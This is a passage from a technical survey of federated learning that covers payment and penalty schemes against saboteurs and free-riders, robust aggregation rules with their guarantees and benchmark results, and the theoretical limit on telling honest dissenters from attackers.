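Adding noise increased the saboteurs' reward when there were no penalties, but not when *C* was large enough. On FeMNIST, a *C* of 0.00005 was enough to deter the noise in the table. Twitter needed a larger *C*, so one honest participant in ten incurred penalties equal to at least two fifths of the damage that the sabotage in the table would have done to the model. Replacing the mean with a median did not remove the incentive, because saboteurs could do as much damage as before by adding more noise. Penalties based on the distance from the median did remove it.

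### Punishing without money

If players cannot pay one another, the server can return a worse answer to a player whose message looks suspicious. In Dorner and colleagues' second scheme, the server adds noise to its answer in proportion to how far the player's message is from the mean. In early versions of their paper, they claimed that this made honesty an equilibrium without further conditions. They later found an error while using a language model to help check the proofs formally. A player willing to ignore the server's answer doesn't care how bad it is, so the player can send unlimited noise.

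The corrected theorem applies only to players who limit the weight they give their own data. A larger *C* raises that limit, but it also makes the server's answers noisier for honest players, whose averages differ by chance. Their formulas give these values for the four hospitals, with λ = 1:

| *C* | Honesty is an equilibrium if players give their own data less than | Squared error when everyone is honest |
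|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 32% of the weight | 3.75 |
| 1 | 76% | 6.25 |
| 10 | 97% | 9.3 |

A hospital alone has an error of 10, and an honest pool of four without the scheme has an error of 2.5, so deterring the more determined saboteurs in a pool that size uses up most of the benefit of pooling. Larger pools do much better. With 100 hospitals and *C* = 0.01, the limit is 90% and the error is 0.2.

### Taking without giving

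A participant that wishes nobody harm may still prefer others to do the work. Suppose hospitals A and B want to estimate the same average, and *m* records give a squared error of 100/*m*. Preparing a record costs A 0.01 and B 0.04, in the same units as the error. Working alone, A would minimise its error plus its costs with 100 records, and B with 50. If they pool their records and A supplies 100, one more from B would reduce the error by only about 0.01. This is less than the 0.04 it would cost B, so B supplies nothing.

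Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022) proved in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* that this happens generally when everyone gets the full shared model and all data are interchangeable. Only the participant with the lowest cost contributes data, and only as much as it would have collected alone. If a problem is too expensive for any participant to take on alone, nobody collects any data.

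They propose to make the quality of the model depend on the contribution, which they call accuracy shaping. A would get a model trained only on its own records until it has supplied 100. After that, each extra record would improve its model by slightly more than the record costs, until A receives the full shared model. B would get similar terms, starting from 50 records. Applied to the two hospitals, their formula gives the last row of this table:

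| Arrangement | Records from A | Records from B | Squared error | A's error plus costs | B's error plus costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each alone | 100 | 50 | 1 for A, 2 for B | 2 | 4 |
| Ordinary pool | 100 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Accuracy shaping | 160 | 90 | 0.4 | 2 | 4 |

Accuracy shaping produces a much better model, but after costs neither hospital is better off than if it had worked alone. The whole gain goes to patients through the better model. This may suit a government that can require hospitals to join, but it gives hospitals little reason to volunteer.

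The scheme also works only if each participant's true costs are known. If A claims that its records cost 0.04 each, it gets the full model for about 85 records instead of 160, and the sum of its error and actual costs falls from 2 to 1.44. *FACT or Fiction* (Bornstein, Mohamed and colleagues, 2024) tries to prevent this with fees, a penalty for supplying less data than a participant would have used alone, and a contest between participants that makes reporting one's true cost the best strategy. It assumes that participants do not collude, have the same kind of data and send genuine updates. Participants could also lie about what kind of data they have. A proof in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) constructs a case with two possible data distributions in which an agent gains by claiming the wrong one.

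A participant may only want a model that is good enough. Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2021), in *One for One, or All for All*, tested this with four participants who each wanted 70% accuracy on handwritten characters. When all four contributed fully to federated averaging, everyone reached the target by the tenth pass in all 100 runs. If one participant, chosen at random, used only a quarter of its data, it still had a 94% chance of reaching the target. No participant could reach the target alone with even half its data. Another algorithm, which reduces the load on participants that have already met their target, cut the chance for the participant using a quarter of its data to 45%.

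Blum and colleagues call an arrangement stable if no participant can contribute less and still meet its target. Stability can require more samples. They constructed a case in which one participant's data are useful to all *k* participants, so about √*k* samples are enough if nearly all come from that participant. But that participant can meet its own target with a sample from any other, so it has no reason to collect the rest, and a stable arrangement needs about *k* samples. In other cases no stable arrangement exists. Suppose three hospitals are arranged in a circle, and each needs one sample, either its own or that of the hospital on its left. Two samples are enough for all three, but whichever two hospitals supply them, one can rely on the other's sample and stop contributing.

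### Whom penalties deter and whom they hurt

Penalties deter participants who weigh the gain from a false update against the penalty. They would not have stopped the clerk who mistakenly typed 60 hours instead of 6. They must also be large enough to outweigh the gain. If ruining a rival's model is worth ten times as much to a hospital as Dorner and colleagues' reward function assumes, *C* must be ten times as large. No penalty may be enough to deter a saboteur who cares only about damage.

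Fines also work only if someone can collect them. Hospitals can sign a contract to pay, but the owner of an anonymous account can simply abandon the account. Chen and Wang designed payments that pass directly between neighbours, without a central server, and always sum to zero. They proved that the total a participant can gain by exaggerating or adding noise stays finite however long training lasts, and that the model still converges to the right answer. *Strategic Incentivization for Locally Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2025) uses tokens instead of money to limit the noise that participants add to protect their privacy. A penalty based on distance applies equally to this noise and to sabotage, even though the noise has an honest purpose.

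Participants can avoid the penalties by colluding. If two of the four hospitals both add 10 minutes to their reports, the mean moves by 5 minutes. On average, all four reports are then equally far from the mean, so the penalties cancel out. The colluders can subtract the extra 5 minutes from the mean, while each of the other two hospitals has an extra squared error of 25. One owner with two accounts could do the same. Dorner and colleagues expect their scheme to resist small coalitions, but not ones large enough to shift the mean.

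The penalties also depend on honest participants being alike. Suppose all four hospitals tell the truth, but operations at one take 12 minutes longer because its patients are older. With *C* at 0.2, that hospital pays a net 14.4 and each of the others receives 4.8, leaving aside chance differences. A saboteur who added noise of 12 minutes would also pay 14.4 on average. Dorner and colleagues acknowledge that participants who expect to be unusual may stay away, and they recommend the scheme only for firms whose data plausibly come from a common source. An unusual hospital that joins can reduce its fine by reporting a figure closer to what it expects from the others. The proof that honesty is an equilibrium excludes this possibility by assuming that participants know nothing about the true average beyond their own data.

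## How do robust aggregation rules limit the harm from bad updates?

Even if a pool cannot fine contributors, it can limit the damage from a false update by changing how the server combines updates. Suppose five participants send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 100 for one parameter. The mean is 20.8, although the four honest updates average 1.0. The median is 1.0, and dropping the highest and lowest values and averaging the rest gives 1.03. Neither method requires the server to know who sent the 100 or why.

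### Four rules

The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean both handle each of an update's many parameters separately. If the server assumes that *f* participants are bad, the trimmed mean drops the *f* highest and *f* lowest values for each parameter before averaging the rest. Both rules can produce a combination of values that no participant sent.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, compares whole updates and returns one of them unchanged. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours, then picks the update with the lowest total. In the example, *f* is 1, so each total covers two neighbours. The total is 0.01 for each 1.0, 0.02 for the 0.9 and the 1.1, and almost 20,000 for the 100, so Krum returns 1.0. A variant called Multi-Krum selects several updates this way and averages them.

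The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. It equals the ordinary median when there is only one parameter. With more parameters there is no formula for it, so the server starts from a guess and improves it step by step.

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared the accuracy of these rules on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The 1,000 participants had different mixes of photographs, and none sent bad updates.

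| Rule | What it ignores | Work per parameter for *n* participants grows with | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Nothing | *n* | 86.6% |
| Median | All but the middle value or two | *n* log *n* | 84.2% |
| Trimmed mean | The *f* highest and *f* lowest values | *n* log *n* | 86.6% |
| Krum | All updates but one | *n*² | 46.9% |
| Multi-Krum | The updates it does not select | *n*² | 86.2% |
| Geometric median | How far away an update is, but not its direction | *n*, at each step | 84.6% |

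With 100 participants, sorting takes roughly 660 comparisons per parameter, while Krum compares 4,950 pairs of updates. Krum also does badly here because it uses only one participant's update each round, and that participant's photographs may not resemble the others'.

Median-like rules can fail completely without any attacker. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives the example of an odd number of participants who each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The mean approaches the correct answer, 0, as the number of participants grows, but the median and Krum always return +1 or −1. In a more realistic test, half of the training images showed one digit, a quarter showed another, and so on. The median, the geometric median and Krum kept choosing gradients from the two most common digits, and the models never learned the other eight.

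### What counts as robust

A useful rule should stay close to the honest participants' mean whatever the others send. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, made this precise. A rule *F* is robust against *f* bad participants out of *n* if there is a constant κ such that

$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}_S\|^2 \;\le\; \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\|x_i - \bar{x}_S\|^2$$

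for every set *S* of *n* − *f* updates, where x̄ₛ is the mean of the set. The left side is the squared error of the rule's output, and the right side is κ times the variance of the updates in *S*. The condition has to hold for every such set because the server does not know which participants are honest.

In the opening example, the honest updates have a variance of 0.005. The trimmed mean's squared error is 0.0011, or 0.22 times the variance, while the plain mean's is 392, or about 78,000 times the variance. A bad update larger than 100 would raise that ratio further, so no κ is large enough for the plain mean.

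No rule can have a κ below *f*/(*n* − 2*f*). Suppose four participants send 0 and one sends 1. If the 1 is false, the honest updates do not vary, so a robust rule has to return 0. But if one of the zeros is false instead, the honest updates are 0, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.1875. The rule would still return 0, giving a squared error of 0.0625. This is a third of the variance, which equals *f*/(*n* − 2*f*) when *n* = 5 and *f* = 1.

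With two bad participants out of 20, this minimum is 0.125. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) lists formulas that guarantee a κ of 0.84 for the trimmed mean, 5.1 for both medians and 6.75 for Krum. The trimmed mean does better because it discards only as much as *f* requires and becomes the plain mean when *f* is 0, while the other rules ignore some honest information even then. A lower κ gives a stronger guarantee for the finished model, since Allouah and colleagues proved that the squared gradient remaining after long training is at most 4κ*G*², where *G*² bounds how far the honest participants' gradients differ. This is a worst-case limit, and a real pool may do much better.

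### Small deviations that add up

A robust rule easily neutralises an outlying update such as 100. It is less effective against several participants whose updates all lean slightly in the same direction but stay as close to the centre as honest ones. These updates cause a smaller error in any one round, but the errors do not cancel out over time.

Suppose chance moves the combined update by about 1 in each round, in a random direction, and a coordinated group moves it by 0.2, always in the same direction. After 100 rounds, the chance movements have mostly cancelled and typically add up to about 10, while the group has moved the model by 20. After 10,000 rounds, the chance movements typically add up to about 100, and the group has moved the model by 2,000.

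Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no rule that considers only the current round, such as the median, trimmed mean, Krum or geometric median, can fully prevent harm from bad updates. For some problems, however long training lasts, the model's expected loss stays above the minimum by an amount proportional to δσ², where δ is the fraction of bad participants and σ² is the variance of honest gradients due to chance. The same limit applies to every method if the bad participants can change each round, so a defence that uses past rounds can avoid it only if the bad participants stay the same.

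### Making honest updates more alike

One way to use past rounds is momentum, in which each participant sends a running average of its gradients:

$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, g_t$$

With the momentum coefficient β at 0.9, the chance variation in each participant's averaged gradient settles at about a nineteenth of the variance of a single gradient. Averaging does not shrink a constant bias, so a group of attackers that wants to stay hidden has to bias its updates much less. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training with momentum converges when the server uses any aggregation rule that meets their definition of robustness. Their proof assumes that participants have similar data. Momentum reduces differences due to chance but not those due to data, so a hospital with older patients will still send different updates.

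Clipping limits how far one update can pull. In centred clipping, the server starts from an estimate *v*, such as the previous round's result, and shortens any difference from *v* that is longer than a radius τ:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|x_i - v\|}\right)$$

If *v* is 1 and τ is 0.5 in the example, the 100 counts as 1.5 and the result is 1.1. With repeated steps, the result settles at 1.125. The calculation takes little computation, and Karimireddy and colleagues describe it as compatible with secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server. But the false update still has as much influence as τ allows. Wang and colleagues proved that the resulting error grows with the fraction of bad participants and with the differences among honest ones.

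Bucketing puts the updates into random groups, averages each group, and applies a robust rule to the averages. With groups of two, this halves the variance among honest updates, but one bad update can spoil its group's average. If six of 20 participants are bad, they can spoil six of the ten averages, which is a majority. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues with 20 participants, several rules tolerated at least six bad participants without bucketing but failed with it once more than four were bad.

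Nearest-neighbour mixing groups updates by similarity, replacing each update with the average of its *n* − *f* nearest updates, including itself. In the example, all four honest updates become 1.0, and the 100 becomes about 25.8. The trimmed mean is then exactly 1.0 instead of 1.03. Allouah and colleagues proved that mixing brings κ for Krum and both medians down to the same order as *f*/*n*, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor. The server must calculate the distance between every pair of updates, as it does for Krum.

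Mixing becomes less reliable as honest participants become less alike, because an honest update's nearest neighbours may then include bad ones. Wang and colleagues varied how much of the training data they sorted by digit before dividing it among participants, 30% of whom were bad. Mixing helped most of the rules when up to 60% of the data was sorted, but above 80% the rules failed even with mixing.

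### Two recent methods

Many robust rules remove suspicious updates and then weight the remaining ones equally. If the removed participants held most of the examples of one category, equal weights may leave the model poor at recognising it. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, a paper at the ICLR 2026 conference, have the server learn the weights during training. In each round it looks for the weights *w* that would give the lowest weighted loss after the next step:

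$$\min_{w}\; \sum_i w_i\, f_i\Big(\theta - \alpha \sum_j w_j\, g_j\Big)$$

Here θ is the current model, α is the step size, and *fᵢ* and *gᵢ* are participant *i*'s loss and gradient. The weights sum to 1, each is capped, and only a set number of participants can have a weight above zero. Each round takes two exchanges because participants must report their losses on a trial model. A bad participant can lie about its loss as well as its gradient, and Parsa and colleagues prove a separate guarantee for that case. Their main guarantee also assumes that no bad update is longer than the longest honest one, which the server can enforce approximately by clipping.

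The tests used 200 participants, 10% to 40% of them bad, on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. When 40% trained on false labels, the method reached 70.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 62.2% for the best alternative. When 40% sent reversed gradients and the honest participants' data differed more, its lead was smaller (59.4% against 56.2%). Against small deviations within the spread of honest updates, the method only matched the best existing defences.

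Wang and colleagues' rule ignores any update outside the radius instead of shortening it, as clipping does. In the opening example, the rule returns 1.0 when it starts from the median, whereas clipping settled at 1.125. The server estimates a suitable radius from the medians of the updates it receives.

The rule was tested against six attacks. This table gives each rule's accuracy under the attack that lowered it most. Random guessing would score about 10%.

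| Rule | MNIST, 6 of 20 participants bad | CIFAR-10, 4 of 25 participants bad |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 86.8% | 51.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 75.4% | 46.8% |
| Krum | 50.3% | 39.9% |
| Geometric median | 9.6% | 53.3% |
| Clipping (in an equivalent form) | 9.8% | 42.2% |
| Wang and colleagues' rule | 93.4% | 68.2% |

The new rule's advantage over clipping comes from attacks with large updates. Wang and colleagues enlarged one of the attacks so that its updates would be larger than the honest ones. Under the attack that used small, hidden deviations, clipping did slightly better, with 95.1% against 93.4% on MNIST and 70.7% against 69.1% on CIFAR-10.

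A server rarely knows which attack to expect. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) found that none of the defences it examined worked against every attack. Switching between defences worked better, but the paper also introduced a new attack that was 5% to 15% more damaging than earlier ones. In *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the server instead uses a small set of checked data to compute a trusted direction, then compares updates with it. This relaxes the usual limit on the share of bad participants, but someone has to supply and check the data.

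The models in these experiments are very small. Parsa and colleagues used networks with three and four layers, and Wang and colleagues used a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10. Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025) tested *PRODIGY*, which gives less weight to updates that are suspiciously alike, on networks with 1.3 and 1.7 million parameters. The language model Covenant-72B has about 40,000 times as many parameters as the larger of these. The rules may work for models of that size, but these experiments are weak evidence that they do.

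### How realistic is the threat?

Many of the experiments also assume that attackers control a large share of the pool. Shejwalkar and colleagues argued in 2021 that this is unrealistic for large deployments. Google's keyboard app has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of them. Buying that many would cost more than $6 billion at the researchers' estimate of $25 per device.

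They consider 0.1% a realistic limit for an attacker who can only corrupt the training data on devices, and 0.01% for one who can also rewrite the updates. They tested both with plain averaging and no defence:

| Task | No attack | 0.1% with corrupted data | 0.01% with rewritten updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
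| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Blanchard and colleagues proved that one participant can move an average anywhere. This remains true in a large pool, but the server uses only a few participants in each round. If 0.01% of participants are bad and the server picks 50 per round, it picks a bad one about once in 200 rounds. Honest updates can presumably repair some of the damage between those rounds.

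Shejwalkar and colleagues seem too generous in concluding that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice. They describe a fall in accuracy from 85% to between 78% and 82% as significant for a commercial service, and two of the losses in the last column are larger than that. In the largest pool they simulated, which had 34,000 participants, 0.01% is three or four devices. Their evidence for simple defences is stronger. When 1% of participants were bad, accuracy under a robust rule fell by less than one point in most settings. Limiting the length of each update protected the model as well as rules that need more computation.

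*Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) tested three known attacks on models that detect cyber threats and found that they had a negligible or minor effect when at most 1% of participants sent false updates.

Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the pool already blocks fake accounts, and argue that a company that can't block them should fix that before using federated learning. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) challenges this assumption by considering an attacker who takes over a few real participants and uses their data to make many fake ones more convincing. The cost of breaking into phones would then no longer limit the attacker's share of the pool. The objection is serious for open pools, where anyone can register, but less so for an app whose maker can check that each device is genuine.

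Attackers may also need less information than many earlier studies assumed. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) reported an attack that broke eight defences without any knowledge of the honest participants' updates or data. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) reported one that got past eight defences although the attackers never communicated with each other. These results weaken the claim that effective attacks need inside knowledge or close coordination, but they do not settle the argument about cost, because an attacker would still have to control enough participants.

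Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only attacks that lower overall accuracy, so their results do not cover backdoors. For small pools of organisations such as hospitals, they found that corrupted data had no effect, even with plain averaging. They did not expect such organisations to tamper with their updates, because contracts bind them and professionals maintain their software. But their simulated pool had 50 members, while the medical federations that Malkani describes have between two and six, so one faulty scanner can affect a sixth to a half of the updates. Aggregation rules work only if fewer than half the members are bad, so they cannot protect two hospitals from each other, and three or four hospitals can tolerate at most one bad member. Krum's guarantee for one bad member requires at least five participants.

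## Can a pool tell an honest dissenter from a saboteur?

Suppose seven hospitals each report the value they want for one parameter. Five report 0 and two report 10. If all seven are honest, the right answer is their mean, 2.86, but if the two are saboteurs, it is 0. The server receives the same seven numbers in both cases, so any rule returns the same answer in both, and that answer is wrong in at least one. Using the median gives 0, which ignores two hospitals that may be honest, while using the mean gives 2.86, which may let two saboteurs change the result.

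Knowing how many participants are bad does not solve this. Suppose the server knows that exactly two of the seven are bad. The honest mean is 0 if they are the two that sent 10, and 4 if they are two of the five that sent 0. Any answer will be off by at least 2 in at least one of these cases.

Information from outside the reports can help. If the server assigns probability *p* to the two hospitals being honest, it minimises its expected squared error by returning 2.86*p*. But it cannot work out *p* from the seven numbers.

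### How far honest participants may differ

The size of the unavoidable error depends on how much honest participants can disagree. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, describe this with two numbers, *G* and *B*. Honest participants satisfy (*G*, *B*)-gradient dissimilarity if, for every setting θ of the parameters,

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H}\|\nabla L_i(\theta) - \nabla L_H(\theta)\|^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2\,\|\nabla L_H(\theta)\|^2$$

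Here *H* is the set of honest participants, *Lᵢ* is participant *i*'s loss, and *L_H* is the average loss over *H*. The left side is the variance of the honest gradients. *G*² limits this variance at the best shared model, where the average gradient is zero, and *B*² limits how fast it grows as the model moves away from that point.

Much of the earlier theory used *G* alone, which fails even for the one-parameter hospital model. Suppose again that hospital A has a 2 cm tumour that took 6 hours and hospital B has a 1 cm tumour that took 2 hours. The best shared *w* is 2.8, where the variance of the two gradients is 2.56. At *w* = 12.8 the variance is about 807, and it keeps growing with *w* because A's loss is steeper than B's, so no constant can limit it. If *B*² is 1, however, a *G*² of 4 is enough for every *w*.

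Allouah and colleagues then proved a limit that applies to every algorithm. Let *f* of the *n* participants be bad, and let the honest participants' average loss curve upwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least μ. Let ε be the most by which the returned model's honest loss may exceed the lowest possible. An algorithm can guarantee ε only if

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \varepsilon \;\ge\; \frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f\,G^2}{n-(2+B^2)f}$$

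The first condition gives the breakdown point. It is one half when *B* is zero, and lower for any larger *B*. This table shows the second condition for 100 participants, with *G*² and μ both equal to 1:

| Bad participants | Error that no algorithm can rule out, *B*² = 0 | The same, *B*² = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.125 |
| 24 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| 25 | 0.06 | Any size |
| 40 | 0.25 | Any size |

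When *B*² is 2, the limit is 25 bad participants. The error rises steeply just below that limit, doubling when the number of bad participants goes from 23 to 24.

One pool can satisfy the definition with many pairs of *G* and *B*. For hospitals A and B, *B*² can be anything above 0.36 if *G*² is large enough. The breakdown point therefore limits what an algorithm can guarantee for every pool that meets the assumption, and a particular pool may tolerate a larger share of saboteurs.

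### Two explanations for the same messages

The proof is a more careful version of the opening example. It divides the participants into three groups. This is how the groups look with 100 participants, 25 of them bad, *B*² = 2, and *G*² and μ equal to 1:

| Group | Members | Loss | Preferred value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissenters | 25 | 1.5(θ − 10)² | 10, strongly |
| Nearly indifferent | 50 | θ²/2400 | 0, very weakly |
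| Opponents | 25 | 1.5θ² | 0, strongly |

1. In the first scenario, the opponents are the bad participants. The other 75 are honest, and their average loss is lowest at about 9.99.
2. In the second scenario, the dissenters are the bad participants, and the honest average loss is lowest at 0.
3. In both scenarios, the bad participants follow the training procedure perfectly, using the losses in the table. The server therefore receives the same messages in every round.
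4. The server has to return the same model in both. If it returns 5, the honest loss is about 12.5 above the minimum in either scenario. Any other value does worse in one of them.
5. If the dissenters want 20 instead of 10, and the middle group's loss is four times flatter, both scenarios still satisfy the assumption. The error is now about 50, and repeating this step makes it as large as one likes.

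The 50 nearly indifferent participants are honest in both scenarios, but they barely affect the average because their loss hardly changes with θ. That leaves two groups of 25 with strong, opposing preferences, and the server cannot tell which group is honest, so a quarter of the participants can be enough to cause a breakdown. With fewer bad participants, *B* limits how flat the middle group's loss can be compared with the others', and the same calculation gives the error bound instead.

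### How close existing methods come

Ordinary training with a robust aggregation rule nearly reaches the limit. Allouah and colleagues proved that after long training, the average squared gradient is at most

$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2}$$

as long as κ*B*² is below 1, where κ is the aggregation rule's robustness constant, as before. Substituting its lowest possible value, *f*/(*n* − 2*f*), gives *fG*²/(*n* − (2 + *B*²)*f*), which matches the lower bound apart from a constant factor.

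No known rule reaches that value exactly. Nearest-neighbour mixing gives an error of the right order, but its guarantee ends at a smaller share of bad participants than the theorem allows. The gap can be large. For example, the trimmed mean with two bad participants out of 20 has a κ of 0.84. If *B*² is 2, κ*B*² is 1.68 and there is no guarantee, even though only 10% of participants are bad and the limit is 25%.

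In one experiment, ten honest participants each had images of a single handwritten digit, and between one and nine bad participants sent reversed gradients. Allouah and colleagues tried four robust rules, each combined with mixing, and all four failed when about a quarter of the pool was bad. This fits a breakdown point below one half, but it tests the formula only loosely. Other rules might not fail, and the researchers could estimate *G* and *B* only roughly, by checking 101 points on a line through the space of parameters.

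A second experiment used a regression task where a bound with *G* alone gives no guarantee. Seven honest participants had one example each, and three bad ones tried four attacks. Training still succeeded. In a larger version with 20 honest participants, the new theory predicted the final loss well when few participants were bad. When more than a quarter were bad, it allowed an error larger than the loss before training, so it gave no useful information.

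### What more data can and cannot settle

The theorem assumes *G* and *B* without explaining where they come from. In *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) calculated the disagreement directly for participants who fit regression models. In the linear case, it has three parts. One comes from differences between the participants' true parameters, one comes from chance in which cases each participant sees, and one grows with the model's distance from the best answer, as the *B*² term does.

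If every participant uses τ new cases in each round, the third part shrinks in proportion to 1/τ. With enough cases, training converges for any fixed κ of order *f*/*n*, provided fewer than half of the participants are bad. κ*B*² no longer needs to be below 1.

This does not contradict the breakdown point, because Toso and colleagues also assume that the inputs have the same spread for every participant. Every participant's loss is then equally steep, which rules out the contest between strong and weak preferences in the earlier proof. Hospitals A and B would not meet this assumption, because their tumours differ in width. A small hospital also cannot supply new patients for every round.

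The first part does not shrink with more data, and it leaves an error of about κ times the average squared difference between the honest participants' true parameters. If the two dissenting hospitals really need a value of 10, a million more patients would only bring their estimates closer to 10.

### When participants want different things

The theorem applies equally whether participants differ in their patients or in their values. Suppose most users in a pool prefer short answers, and one prefers the detailed answer every time. That user's labels are the exact reverse of the others'. In a standard attack called label flipping, a bad participant reverses its labels before training. A saboteur who shares the majority's taste and flips every label would send the same data as the honest user who prefers detail.

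Choosing *G* and *B* for such a pool therefore means deciding how far an honest participant's wishes may differ from everyone else's. If the limit is low, the pool treats strong dissent as evidence of bad faith, but raising the limit allows more damage, because the unavoidable error is proportional to *G*². The server cannot simply measure the right limit from the updates it receives, since it does not know which ones are honest.

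Most guarantees depend on some assumption of this kind. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for resisting bad participants, protecting privacy, or both. Several of these methods assume a fixed limit on the length of every gradient, an assumption that fails even for a simple squared error. The paper's own method does not need that limit, but when some participants are bad, its error still depends on how much the honest ones differ.

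Strong filtering can remove a minority's influence completely. In the opening example, the median is 0 whether two or three of the seven hospitals want 10. If a fourth also wants 10, the median jumps to 10 and the other three hospitals lose all their influence. The mean would instead rise from 2.86 to 4.29 to 5.71.

Malkani measured which members robust rules discount in three real medical datasets. The median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and clipping all gave less influence to the member whose updates were furthest from the others'. In the heart disease data, that was the smallest of four hospitals, with 6% of the training cases. In the breast cancer and skin lesion data, the rules tended to discount larger members, so having unusual updates mattered more than being small.

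Weighting members by how many cases they have can create the opposite problem. One centre held 53.4% of the skin images, so a weighted median returned that centre's update, and the model collapsed if the centre sent bad updates.

Malkani also trained models with one member missing, which shows how much accuracy a pool loses by expelling an honest hospital. Under rules that count every member equally, removing the largest skin centre lowered accuracy by 7.5 to 10.4 percentage points. When that centre stayed in the pool and attacked it, accuracy was only 2.3 to 3.8 points lower than when the centre was missing. Under these rules, wrongly expelling the centre would therefore have reduced accuracy more than wrongly keeping it. The difference was even larger in the heart data, where wrongly expelling a member lost 15.0 to 19.1 points and wrongly keeping one lost at most 2.6. These figures cover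 simple models and known attacks. Under rules that weighted members by their data, an attack by the skin centre lowered accuracy by 16.1 to 25.1 points.

### Ways around the limit

A pool can avoid the dilemma by changing what participants send, returning more than one answer, or using information that the updates do not contain.

| Approach | What it needs | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
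| Reweighted losses | An agreed mix of categories, examples of each, and fewer than half bad | Participants who label the same case differently |
| A list of models | A minimum share of honest participants, and test data at each | Honest participants who prefer different models |
| Trusted reference data | Clean data that represent everyone the pool should serve | Who chooses the data |
| Personal models | Enough local data to train or choose a model | Whose contributions to include |

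Honest updates often differ because participants' data contain different proportions of each category. Suppose 80% of hospital A's scans are benign and 20% are malignant, while hospital B has the reverse. At both hospitals, the average gradient is +1 for benign scans and −1 for malignant ones. Averaged over all its scans, A sends 0.6 and B sends −0.6, so a saboteur could send any value between the two without standing out.

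*A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (Erbani, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) has participants reweight their errors as if they all had the same mix of categories. If the target is half benign and half malignant, A, whose cases are 80% benign, multiplies its benign errors by 0.625 and its malignant errors by 2.5. B does the opposite. Both now send 0, so a saboteur who sends 0.6 is easier to spot.

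The server must set the target before training. If it bases the target on the proportions that participants report, bad participants can lie, although Erbani and colleagues found that lying had limited influence. They report that the method clearly outperformed existing defences when participants had different data. It needs no trusted data and no estimate of how many participants are bad. But a hospital with two malignant scans would give those two heavy weight, and a hospital with none could not match the target. Reweighting also doesn't help when two users rate the same pair of answers in opposite ways, because their gradients for that pair still point in opposite directions.

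**Returning a list.** In the opening example, a server that returns both 0 and 2.86 has included the right answer in either case, though somebody still has to choose between them. List-decodable learning uses this idea. It produces a short list of answers with a guarantee that at least one is good, and it can work even when most participants are bad.

Liu, Shan and colleagues, in *LiD-FL*, apply it to federated learning. In each round:

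1. The server picks one model from its list and one participant, both at random.
2. The participant trains the model and returns an update, which produces a new model for the list.
3. Every participant votes for one model. Honest participants choose the one with the lowest loss on their own test data.
4. The server removes the model with the fewest votes.

The list needs at least 1/γ models, rounded down, where γ is the honest share of participants. Suppose 14 of 35 participants (40%) are honest. The list then holds two models, and each vote is among three. If all 14 honest participants choose the same model, the attackers can remove it only by giving more than 14 votes to each of the other two. That takes at least 30 votes, and the attackers have 21.

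Liu and colleagues tested the method on handwritten characters from 62 classes, with 60% of participants bad and six kinds of attack. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any of the attacks:

| Method | Simple linear classifier | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 2% | 1% |
| Geometric median | 2% | 1% |
| Mean with limited update lengths | 1% | 0% |
| LiD-FL | 55% | 71% |

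These figures are for the best model on the final list, so they assume that participants can identify it with their own tests. When attackers sent random noise to the neural network, LiD-FL was less accurate than limiting the length of updates (71% versus 78%). Using only one participant per round also wastes the others' computing power.

The bigger limitation is that all participants drew their data from the same source, in both the experiments and the proof. Suppose their data differ, and seven of the 14 honest participants prefer model X while the other seven prefer model Y. The 21 attackers can give eight votes to a harmful model and 13 to Y. X then has the fewest votes, so the server removes it. Y is still a good model, but the attackers have chosen which honest group loses its preferred one. Liu and colleagues leave the case of participants with different data to future work.

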